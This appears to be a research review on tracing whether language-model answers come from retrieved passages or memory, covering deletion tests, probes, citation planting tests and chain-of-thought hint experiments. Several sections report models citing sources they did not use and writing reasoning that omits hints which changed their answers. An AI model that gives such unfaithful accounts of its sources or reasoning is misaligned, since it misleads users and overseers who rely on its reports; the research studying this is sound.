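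The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, with some baseline examples outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a wide choice of behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size are. The theorem covers only the worst case, so the scores might still work for models that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training networks on standard tables and images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Simpler methods, such as the plain gradient, could do better on the tables but not on the images.

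The theorem does not apply directly to deleting passages, because a passage can only be present or absent, but a smaller example shows the same weakness. Suppose one model answers correctly with at least one of two passages, while another needs both. The Shapley value and the linear fit give each passage 1/2 for both models, yet deleting one passage changes only the second model's answer.

Here a single deletion answers the question that the scores could not. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach in general, deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and then querying it repeatedly to find out. Their theorems are therefore a reason to distrust some summaries of queries, but not the queries themselves. Further queries cannot help with the models that give the same answer to every text.

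*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that scores for single features fail on very simple functions, even with only one group of correlated features. It also shows that scoring features in groups can avoid the problem, which is a reason to test A and B as a pair.

### Following gradients inside the model

Someone with the weights can in principle tell apart models that always give the same answers but calculate them differently. In practice, researchers need a way to recognise which of a model's billions of calculations carry information from a passage.

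*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method for this, called MIRAGE. It first measures how much the model's probabilities for each token of the answer change when the documents are removed. For tokens with a large change, it finds the token the model would have given the highest probability without the documents. It then uses gradients to find the words in the documents that favour the actual token over this alternative, and cites the documents that contain them.

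On questions in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human judgements in 79.0% to 86.7% of cases on average, depending on the settings. A much larger model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, reached 84.2% with machine translation and 68.0% without it. The people judged whether each document supported the answer, so a high score shows that MIRAGE finds supporting documents, but is only indirect evidence that it finds the ones used by the model that wrote the answer.

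MIRAGE can also miss a source when the model could answer without the documents. Such a model might give "Lund" nearly the same probability with and without them. MIRAGE would then probably not search for a source, even if the model took the name from C.

Later methods address other weaknesses. Liaw and colleagues point out that gradients can underestimate the effect of a deletion, because a gradient measures only the effect of a slight change. Their higher-order terms correct for this, but only for one deletion at a time, so they would not reveal that A and B matter together. Brink and colleagues instead trained a classifier to recognise the source of an answer from the model's internal activity.

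### Training a probe to recognise the source

To train such a classifier, called a probe, researchers need examples with a known source. Brink and colleagues made them from Wikipedia passages, so that each answer had only one possible source:

1. They picked names from a passage and used three kinds of prompt to test whether a model could produce each name without it.
2. If the model produced the name in any test, they removed every mention of it from the passage, so that the model had to use its weights.
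3. If it failed every test, they left the name in, so that the model had to read it. They removed a different name instead, because otherwise the probe could have learned to look for missing names.
4. They asked the model to complete a sentence with the name and recorded its internal activity as it did so.

This gave them 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each of the two sources, averages the two results and has a maximum of 1. The best probe scored 0.96. Classifiers that saw only the passage text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording revealed some, but not most, of the answer.

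A simpler probe also worked on other question sets. It was right for 92% to 99.6% of questions that came with a passage the models needed, and for 95.5% to 99.6% of questions without a passage. These results alone are weak evidence, because a probe that only detected whether there was a passage would also do well. But when the researchers paired known facts with unrelated passages, the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to the weights.

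A harder test used unrelated passages that contained the correct answer. The simpler probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex probe's score fell to 0.541, close to chance. Both probes evidently relied partly on whether the answer appeared in the text.

When the model could answer from memory and the passage also contained the answer, Brink and colleagues' probe labelled 87.1% of answers as coming from the context. They conclude that models usually rely on the context when either source would be enough, but they had no independent label to check this against. The passage contained the answer in all the training examples that required the context and in none that required memory. The probe may therefore have detected only that the answer was in the passage, not that the model took it from there. The probe also assigns each answer to a single source, even if the model used both.

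### Does the model use what a probe can read?

Information can be present in a model's internal activity without affecting its answer. Shih and colleagues tested whether it affects the answer by changing the activity. They first compared the average activity for confident and doubtful wording, using prompts in which the context agreed with the model's memory. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction that represents how authoritative a statement sounds.

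They then took pairs of prompts that made the same false claim with different authority, and swapped the part of the activity that lay along this direction at eight of the model's layers (the successive stages of its calculation). If the direction affects the answer, a rumour should then have more influence and a confident claim less.

Shih and colleagues report that these exchanges reproduced 68% of the wording's effect in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while random directions had almost no effect. These figures add up the results of exchanges made both ways, so a perfect result would be 200%, and the average exchange shifted the answers by 15% to 34% of the original difference. This is good evidence that the direction affects the choice between context and memory, but most of the effect remains unexplained.

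The directions also worked less well on other kinds of questions. A direction learned from questions about colours reproduced only 9% of the effect on questions about what objects were made of, compared with 57% for one learned from that kind of question. In another test, a direction learned from facts about states could identify the authority of statements about countries almost perfectly, and vice versa, yet swapping the activity along these directions had almost no effect on the answers. The researchers changed only one layer at a time in that test, and changing several at once might have had more effect. Still, a probe's accuracy alone does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

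These exchanges reveal an effect by changing the answer, so, like conflict tests, they run into difficulty when the sources agree. If both sources give "Lund", making the model depend more on its memory would leave the answer unchanged. A researcher would need to trace the name from C through the model's calculations and show that this route produced the answer in the original run.

### Training models to report what influenced them

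Another approach is to train a model to predict how changes to its input would affect its answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, added hints such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether Qwen3-8B changed its answer when they removed the hint. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, what the new answer would be.

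The copy was exactly right in 83.4% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same task, was right in 58.1%, and Qwen3-8B without the training was right in 8.9%. The untrained model predicted in 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, but removing it changed the answer in about half.

Li and colleagues take the copy's lead over Llama as evidence that models have privileged access to their own workings. A simpler explanation for this task is that the copy could have answered the question while ignoring the hint and reported whether the result differed. That would require no insight into how the original answer came about, and Llama would be worse at it because its answers would often differ from the original model's. The copy's lead in their test on changes to Qwen's internal activity is harder to explain this way, but it was also smaller, with the copy right in 64.0% of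 cases and Llama in 54.1%.

An outsider could try the experiment with hints on a hosted model that allows fine-tuning, since collecting the training examples requires only text. But the examples record what happens when someone deletes part of the input. Deleting C would not change the answer of either the model that reads C or the model that remembers "Lund", so the correct report is the same for both. Training on such examples therefore can't teach either model to report whether it read C or remembered "Lund".

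## Can the model be asked which evidence it used?

Someone who wants to know where "Lund" came from could ask the model. Many products do this by instructing the model to add a citation after each sentence. A model can also write out its reasoning, copy the sentences it considers relevant, or describe a change to the documents that would have led it to answer "Berg". All of these methods need only text access, and a citation takes a few tokens, while a deletion test can take hundreds of calls. But the model generates these reports in the same way as the rest of its reply, so they can be wrong too.

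### Correct citations and faithful citations

Suppose the model writes "Lund was mayor when the bridge opened" and cites A and C. A reader can open those passages and check whether the citation is correct, meaning that they support the sentence. This can't show that the citation is faithful, meaning that the model relied on those passages, because the model could have answered from memory and added the same citation afterward.

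Some systems write the whole answer first and then search for text that agrees with it to cite. Wallat and colleagues regard such citations as unfaithful by design, although the search may happen to find a passage the model used. In other systems the model writes its citations along with the answer, which makes faithful citations more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

According to Wallat and colleagues, if someone alters the relevant facts in a cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach it another way. This is hard to check from outside, because a model that answers from memory instead may give the same answer. They also argue that adding irrelevant text should not change a faithful citation as long as the answer stays the same, which an outsider can check.

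### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites a source for individual phrases.
2. The researchers copy one cited phrase, usually two to four tokens long, and add it to the end of a document that the model did not cite for that phrase.
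3. The model answers the question again with the altered document in its context.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered document for the phrase.

In the mayor example, the test would be to add "Lund" to the end of D, the passage about the harvest festival, and see whether the model cites D. The added word doesn't indicate who was mayor when the bridge opened, and C is still available.

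The original phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers, and Wallat and colleagues calculated their results from those. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, 57% when the model had rated it as relevant but never cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. They concluded that post-rationalization is common. They acknowledged that the test assumes the planted phrase doesn't change how the model finds its answer, which they could not verify without examining the model's internal activity.

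### Repeating the test with a control

The model might have cited some of those documents without the planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore subtracted the rate without it:

attributable rate = share of claims citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 500 questions from each of four collections. The model had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. The researchers then took the four consecutive words with the most letters from a sentence and added them to another passage.

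Their main version used passages that the search had returned but the model had not cited. The control rate is zero by design, because removing the four words restores the original prompt. With no randomness in its replies, the model then repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that sentence.

The control matters more for passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Because the researchers selected passages that the model already cited, the rate without the planted words is 100% if any citation of the passage counts. The rate with the planted words is 79% to 90%, so these high rates are not evidence that the words caused the citations. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, the attributable rate was 10.6% to 19.7%.

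The table gives the main version's results for the base model and for three search agents that other researchers trained from it. The first three collections use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses web pages.

| Collection | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
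| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Wallat and colleagues found a rate of 57%, while Khan and Bhuyan found at most 14.8% for their base model. The missing control probably doesn't explain the difference, because both figures come from passages the model had not cited, where the control rate is zero if replies don't vary at random. Leaving out answers in which the phrase did not reappear can't explain it either, because counting them all as failures to cite the altered document would still give a rate of at least 36%. The two studies used different models and citation formats, and Wallat and colleagues planted a whole cited phrase, while Khan and Bhuyan planted only part of a sentence.

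The three agents were trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Their reward depended on whether the final answer matched a reference answer, and R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search. None was rewarded for citing the right passage, and none cited detectably better than the base model. On RAGTruth, R-Search did worse than the base model by 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8), but this difference was not statistically significant in two other versions of the analysis.

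The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points, which is half the base model's rate on NQ, so it could have missed a useful improvement from training. For Search-R1 on NQ, the confidence interval runs from 6.9 points better than the base model to 4.2 points worse. The agents had also learned to run their own searches over several steps, but the study gave them five fixed passages. It also didn't include a model fine-tuned on the same data by another method, so it can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

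### What does a moved citation show?

One question in the study was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The base model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. Khan and Bhuyan say the model cited a source it did not use.

The citation clearly depended on the wording of the passage. The original answer may still have relied on the article about Ledger, because a model could take its answer from one passage and then choose a citation by matching words. The table shows the results the test would give for four simple models in the mayor example, if each originally cites C for Lund's name and the investigator then plants the answer's words in D.

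| Where the name came from | How the model chooses a citation | Did the original citation name the real source? | Can the citation move to D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | By matching words | Yes | Yes |
| C | By meaning | Yes | No |
| The weights | By matching words | No | Yes |
| The weights | By meaning | No | No |

Whether the citation moves depends on how the model chooses citations, not on where it found the name. A model that always answers from memory but carefully picks a supporting passage to cite would pass the test, although its citations are unfaithful.

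Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the cartoon summary could count as following instructions. The model was told in the prompt to use only the numbered passages, and after the planting the summary does contain words from the claim. They did not check by hand how often this was the better explanation.

Invented facts would make the test more informative. If a model can name a fictional mayor only when C is present, and its citation still moves to D, then the model relied on C but chose its citation by matching words. The planted phrase must not reveal the mayor's name when C is absent.

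### How one model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find out what determines whether a model cites. They asked each question twice, once with a single sentence in the context that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda," and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same structure. They instructed the model to add a citation only for information from the document.

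Immediately after the answer, they measured how strongly the model preferred an opening bracket, which starts a citation, to a full stop. They then used activation patching, which copies part of the internal activity from one run into the other, to see how far this preference moved:

score = (preference after patching − preference in the irrelevant run) / (preference in the relevant run − preference in the irrelevant run)

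A score of 0 meant that copying activity from the relevant run into the irrelevant one had no effect, and a score of 1 meant that it fully restored the tendency to cite.

An early layer processed the word "Uganda" in the document, which affected the model's activity when "Uganda" appeared again in the question. Many parts in layers 10 to 20 then passed the signal on, and later layers favoured the bracket over the full stop. Disrupting one of the middle parts removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but restoring a single part typically recovered only 10% to 30%. The model seems to cite only when several conditions hold.

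The main evidence for name matching comes from the second "Uganda". The question has the same words in both runs, so any difference in activity at that point must come from the document. Copying this activity was enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on a shallow check of whether the same name appears in the document and the question.

The comparison does not fully support this conclusion. The relevant sentence contains both the name from the question and the answer, while the irrelevant sentence contains neither. The signal could therefore indicate either that the name appeared before or that the sentence answers the question. A document stating that Uganda borders Kenya would help distinguish these possibilities, because it repeats the name without giving the capital.

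They also suggest that the model may cite through a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer, because activity at the answer was not among the strongest influences on citing. But they did not trace how the model produced the answer, and the two processes may overlap. When they strengthened the citing parts on questions with several documents, the share of correct answers also rose, from 55% to 64%.

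Strengthening the parts they found restored over 90% of missing citations on the simple questions, and weakening them removed 9 of 13 wrong ones. But on the questions with several documents, the share of replies citing exactly the right documents rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%. How this model chooses among several sources remains largely unexplained, and other models may work differently.

### Training models to cite better

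Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used deletion tests to train a model to cite. Let r be a sentence in the reply, N the full set of passages and E the passages that the model cites for r. One part of the reward measures how far the probability of r falls without the cited passages, and the other how well it holds up with only those passages:

drop = log p(r | N) − log p(r | N without E)

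hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | N)

Adding the two gives:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | N without E)

For each sentence, the model generates ten possible citations and keeps the one with the highest reward. The researchers also trained the model to prefer replies with these citations to its original replies. Together, the two methods raised its citation score from 73.8 to 79.1 out of 100 on five sets of long-document tasks. GPT-4o calculated this score by judging whether the cited sentences supported each statement, so it measures correctness and doesn't show whether the citations became more faithful.

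The reward works well on the original mayor example, where the model has no information about the town beyond the passages. Suppose the probability of "Lund" is 0.99 when the passages supply both the year and the name, and 0.01 otherwise. Citing either A and C or B and C gives a reward of log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. Citing C alone gives 0 because C doesn't include the year. Unlike leave-one-out, the reward shows that the answer requires A or B.

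But citing all four passages also earns 4.6, so adding an irrelevant passage doesn't lower the score. This weakness may be part of the reason the citations selected for training tended to be slightly longer than the originals. A model trained on them without correction cited far too much, and its precision on one collection fell from 77.9 to 62.9. The researchers solved this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the rejected replies, so that length no longer distinguished the better reply.

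Memorized facts cause a problem that balancing the lengths can't solve. If the model has memorized that Lund was mayor, "Lund" has about the same probability with any set of passages, so every citation gets a reward near 0 and small accidental differences determine which one scores highest. If the model has memorized only the year, citing C alone gets the full 4.6, though the reader still needs a source for the year.

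Earlier sentences of the reply can have the same effect as memory, because they stay in the context during the deletion tests. If the reply has already named Lund, a later sentence about him may remain likely without the passages. Training might still teach general habits that carry over to such cases, but the test of support can't show whether the model used what it cites.

Khan and Bhuyan propose a different reward, which would penalise a model when its citation follows planted words. That could discourage word matching, but a model could still earn the full reward by answering from memory and choosing its citations by meaning.

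### Written reasoning that leaves out a hint

A model's reasoning is harder to check than a citation because it can mention many influences and omit others. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested for such omissions by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that it did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

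Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the models switched to it in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with a range of 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The type of hint also made a large difference:

| Hint | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
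| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the model may have changed. A second judging method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave 82.6% overall. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. These rates therefore depend on the hints and the judging method as much as on the model.

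An outsider often sees only the final answer, because some companies withhold the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, so the hint may not be left out more than anything else.

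Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A passage that supports the right answer is more like a helpful hint, so the rates for misleading hints may overstate how often models mention the evidence they use.

An advantage of hint experiments over planting tests is that researchers have good evidence that the hint affected the answer, because the model answered differently without it. Some answers may still have changed by chance, because Young ran each version only once. But this works only when the hint changes the answer. If a hint says "Lund" and the model would have answered "Lund" anyway, the comparison can't show whether the reasoning should have mentioned the hint.

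### Can reasoning be informative without being complete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a model's stated reasoning can omit an influence on its answer without being unfaithful. The answer depends on a huge number of calculations, and a few paragraphs can't mention them all, so the reasoning may describe some real influences and leave out others.

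They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, whose reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint changed the answer. They then replaced this reasoning with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one, which means the reasoning had contributed to the original answer in those cases. They also report that reasoning can carry part of a hint's influence to the answer without mentioning the hint.

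Another experiment asked whether the models would mention the hint if they had more chances. The researchers generated 128 replies to each question. If n of these gave the answer in the hint and c of those n mentioned the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen replies mentions it is:

faithful@k = 1 − (ways to choose k replies from the n − c that omit the hint) / (ways to choose k replies from all n)

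When the hint was a professor's opinion, this averaged nearly 0.9 across questions for one model with 16 replies. The other two models stayed below 0.5. More replies made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or used black squares to mark an answer.

The increase is weak evidence that the reasoning was incomplete rather than unfaithful, which is how Zaman and Srivastava interpret it. If each reply has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 replies will include at least one mention about 89% of the time, but someone who reads only one reply usually won't see the hint mentioned. The replies are also separate runs, so a mention in one doesn't make the account in another more accurate.

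Their test with the three dots makes a better case, because it shows that the written reasoning can affect the answer even when it omits the hint. In the mayor example, a model might write that the bridge opened in 1932 and that Lund was mayor then. These steps could have produced the answer even if the model doesn't say whether it took the year from A, B or its weights. The reasoning would then help explain how the model reached "Lund" without showing which passages it used.

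### Asking for evidence or a different question

A model can also pick out the sentences that justify its answer. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) compared the evidence that two closed commercial models selected with evidence that people had marked in five datasets. The models were more likely to give the wrong answer when they selected the wrong evidence. Poor evidence is therefore a useful warning that the answer may be wrong, though a confusing document could cause both errors. As with MIRAGE, agreement with human labels doesn't show that the model used those sentences.

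The researchers also found that errors in selecting evidence mostly did not coincide with errors in interpreting it, so a model that fails to point to the right sentence may still be able to interpret that sentence correctly.

A model's counterfactual explanation is easier to test. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked seven open models to rewrite a question so that their answer would change to a specified one. They then gave each model its own rewritten question to see whether it produced that answer.

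For example, Llama-3.1-70B correctly worked out that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. When the researchers asked it to change the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed the starting weight from two pounds to three. The correct answer to the new problem was 22, but the model answered 26.

On these school mathematics problems, the rewritten question led to the intended answer in 0% to 13% of cases, depending on the model. On film reviews, where the models had to turn a positive review negative or the reverse, the rate was 42% to 99%. Neither result cleanly measures self-knowledge. Writing a mathematics problem with a given answer takes arithmetic, and the researchers had asked for answers without written working. Rewriting a film review takes only an understanding of film reviews, and the models often changed so much that the rewrite didn't show which words had mattered.

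The earlier conversation also affected the results. Mistral Small's success rate on the mathematics problems rose from 0% to 86% when the request and the intended answer were still in its context. An investigator should therefore test a rewritten question in a new conversation.

Counterfactuals are useful even if the model has no special insight into itself, because an investigator can test them. If asked what would make it answer "Berg", a model might suggest changing the year to 1937 in both A and B. The investigator can send the edited passages in several new conversations and count how often the model answers "Berg".

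## Do the passages that change an answer help the people who read them?

Suppose an investigator has tested enough deletions to establish that the model stops answering "Lund" when passage C is removed, or when A and B are both removed. How useful this finding is depends on what someone wants to do with it.

### Three uses of an explanation

To check whether "Lund" is true, a reader needs the year of the opening, which is in both A and B, and the list of mayors, which is in C. Leave-one-out gives A and B a score of zero, so a product that displayed only passages with positive scores would omit the year. The reader would still need C and either A or B even if the model had remembered the answer or taken the first name in C.

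Someone else may want to predict what the model will do next, for example whether it will correctly answer the question about the town hall fire. Reading A and C won't help them much, because a model that uses a shortcut gives the same answer. They need to know how edits, such as a different year or a reversed list, affect the answer.

If the bridge really opened in 1937, an editor who wants to repair the document store has to correct A, B and any other document that gives the old year. An explanation that listed only A and C would satisfy the reader, but the editor might correct A and miss B, and the model would receive two different years.

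Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), separates an explanation's utility from its faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation has utility if it helps someone achieve a goal, such as making a more accurate decision, so it can have utility for one goal and none for another. If a model takes the first name in C, naming C alone is faithful and would help someone anticipate the model's mistakes, but it wouldn't help a reader check the date.

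### Sentences that convince both models and people

A sentence that changes a model's answer sometimes changes people's answers in the same direction. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, tested this with multiple-choice questions about short texts. They gave each possible answer its own program, called an evidence agent, which picked sentences from the text to convince a second program, the judge. The judge was a question-answering model that saw only the chosen sentences. An agent arguing for answer i picked them one at a time:

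next sentence = the sentence s that maximizes p(answer i | question, options, sentences already chosen, s)

Some agents tried every sentence on the judge. Others learned to predict how the judge would react and chose their sentences from the prediction.

The questions came from RACE and DREAM, two collections of English exams for Chinese students. Each question has four options in RACE and three in DREAM. Teachers had written the wrong options to be plausible, so an agent could usually find some argument for them.

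Perez and colleagues then had people act as the judge. For 100 questions from each collection, people saw only the question, the options and one sentence from the text that an agent had picked to support one of the options. The table shows how often people chose the agent's option on RACE.

| Sentence shown | When the agent's option was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 15.8% |
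| Picked by a person | 75.1% | 30.4% |
| Picked by an agent that tried every sentence on the judge | 68.4% | 28.4% |
| Picked by an agent that predicted the judge's reaction | 74.6% | 31.1% |

The best agent's sentences influenced people about as much as sentences that other people had picked, including toward wrong answers. A single sentence quoted from the text roughly doubled the share of people who chose a wrong option.

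Predicting the judge's reaction worked better than testing it. Perez and colleagues suggest this is because trying every sentence can turn up one that sways the judge through a quirk that people don't share, and such quirks are hard to predict. A difference of a few percentage points on only 100 questions is weak evidence for this explanation, but they also give an example of a sentence that swayed the judge without being valid evidence for a person.

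In another test, people saw sentences for all the options together. On RACE they read an average of 3.3 sentences instead of 18.2 and got up to 73.2% right, compared with 82.3% for people who read the whole text and 52.5% for those who read none of it. On DREAM the best result was 83.8%, compared with 93.0% with the whole text and 43.3% with none. So about a fifth of the sentences gave people roughly 70% of the benefit of the full text on RACE and 80% on DREAM.

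Finding these sentences did not always require testing how a model reacted to them. The 73.2% on RACE came from agents that looked for sentences resembling the answer options. The best result for agents that tried to convince BERT, the most capable type of judge in the study, was 72.4%. On DREAM, an agent that tried to convince BERT did best.

These results don't show why the judge gave its original answer. One DREAM text is a conversation about how the world might change in the next 50 years, and the question asks what the speakers are discussing. For each of the three options, an agent found a sentence that made the judge more than 99% confident in that option. The judge can give only one answer when it reads the whole conversation, so at least two of those sentences had this effect only because they were shown alone.

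### Fragments that convince only the model

A year earlier, Feng, Wallace and colleagues had produced evidence that was enough to preserve a model's answer but was useless to people (*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, 2018). They used input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the word that seems to matter least and stops when any further deletion would change the model's answer.

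In one example, a text describes how Nikola Tesla spent an investor's money on experiments in Colorado Springs. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to the single word "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Another question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the text named both teams' practice grounds. The first word removed was "Broncos". Without it, a person can't tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9.

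Feng and colleagues gave people 200 reduced examples from each of three tasks, all of which the model had answered correctly. For questions about texts, people's scores for word overlap with the right answer fell from 80.6 to 31.7. For questions about pictures, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. When choosing between the reduced version and one with words deleted at random, people split almost evenly.

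In the Tesla and Broncos examples, the researchers shortened only the question and left the text complete. The experiment therefore shows that the model needed very little of the question, but it did not test how much of the text the model needed.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Nobody had trained the models to give low-confidence answers to meaningless fragments, so they gave confident ones. When the researchers trained them to do so, the average length of the reduced questions rose from 2.3 words to 5.0, and accuracy on normal questions did not fall.

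A similar problem affects programs that recognise images. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that some stayed confident even when 95% of an image was hidden and people could no longer recognise anything in what was left.

These were small models, each trained for a single task, and a current chatbot might well respond to "did" with a request for clarification. Deleting whole passages also leaves the remaining text readable. But passages that are sufficient for a model to produce its answer can still be inadequate for a reader, because current models also answer many questions correctly from documents that don't contain enough evidence to verify the answer.

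### What makes a source convincing?

When sources disagree, a model may also choose between them for reasons a careful reader would not accept. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages that disagreed about questions such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph arguing for "yes" and one arguing for "no", and told it to use only that text. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model agreed with it.

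They then edited the paragraphs and measured the win rates again. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with this, an opening line stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Changes that should make a text more credible, such as adding scientific references or a more objective tone, mostly made no difference or lowered it.

Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and ignore qualities that people value. Their evidence about what people value comes from earlier studies of how people judge websites, not from a new test. It also isn't clear that the models were wrong to ignore the added references, because adding references to a weak argument doesn't make it stronger.

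The models were from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and the researchers left out details such as web addresses and publication dates. More recent models do respond when the prompt identifies the source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models with invented sources and found that they preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. But repeating the less credible information could reverse this preference.

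Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether models act on what they know about a source. In each scenario, two sources disagreed about a fact, and one had a better record of earlier reports that had proved correct. The researchers asked the model, in separate conversations, which source had the better record and which claim it supported. They then swapped the two records and measured the change:

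effect of the swap = share of answers siding with source 2 when it has the better record − share siding with it when it has the worse record

The table gives the results for six of the 13 models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last column shows how many percentage points the choices moved depending on whether the reports came from independent evidence or shared an origin.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of independence |
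|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All six models could almost always identify the more reliable source, but not all of them used that information when answering. GPT-6 Sol's answers always agreed with the more reliable source, while Qwen3.8-27B's answers didn't depend on which source was more reliable. So someone who sees a model correctly describe a source as reliable can't conclude that the source's reliability affected the model's answer.

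The scenarios had no correct choice, so a low number is not an error. The effect of the swap also depends on the instructions. For two of the Qwen models, adding a principle for weighing evidence raised it by 39.2 and 47.2 points, compared with giving them the same evidence as a structured record. Zhang and colleagues did not test people, so their results show how much models differ from one another, but not which is closest to a human reader.

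If the engineering survey copied its date from the newspaper, a careful reader would count the two as one source. A model that responds to repetition might become more confident because the date appears twice. Deleting the survey would then change the model's output, even though the survey adds no independent evidence for 1932.

### Do people read the evidence?

Passages can help only if people look at them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 208 people recruited online. The experiment also forms a chapter of Sun's thesis. Each person assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, they saw a true-or-false verdict from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with a percentage for its certainty, and could click to open two evidence documents on the same page. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether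 to use the verdict or do more research.

The researchers divided the participants into three groups. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's certainty, and the third saw no explanation.

| | Verdict explained | Certainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
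| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Participants given an explanation read fewer documents, but they were not significantly more or less likely to accept wrong verdicts. Participants said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information.

Warren and colleagues conclude that having the evidence let people evaluate the system's output successfully. The experiment can't show how much the evidence helped, because every group had it. Participants accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts and declined to use about a quarter of the correct ones.

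To explain the model's certainty, the researchers used a method that looks for agreements and conflicts in the text that affect how sure the model is. To explain the verdict, they asked the model to justify it from the documents. The first kind of explanation is closer to a list of what changes the model's output, and the second is closer to a list of what supports the answer.

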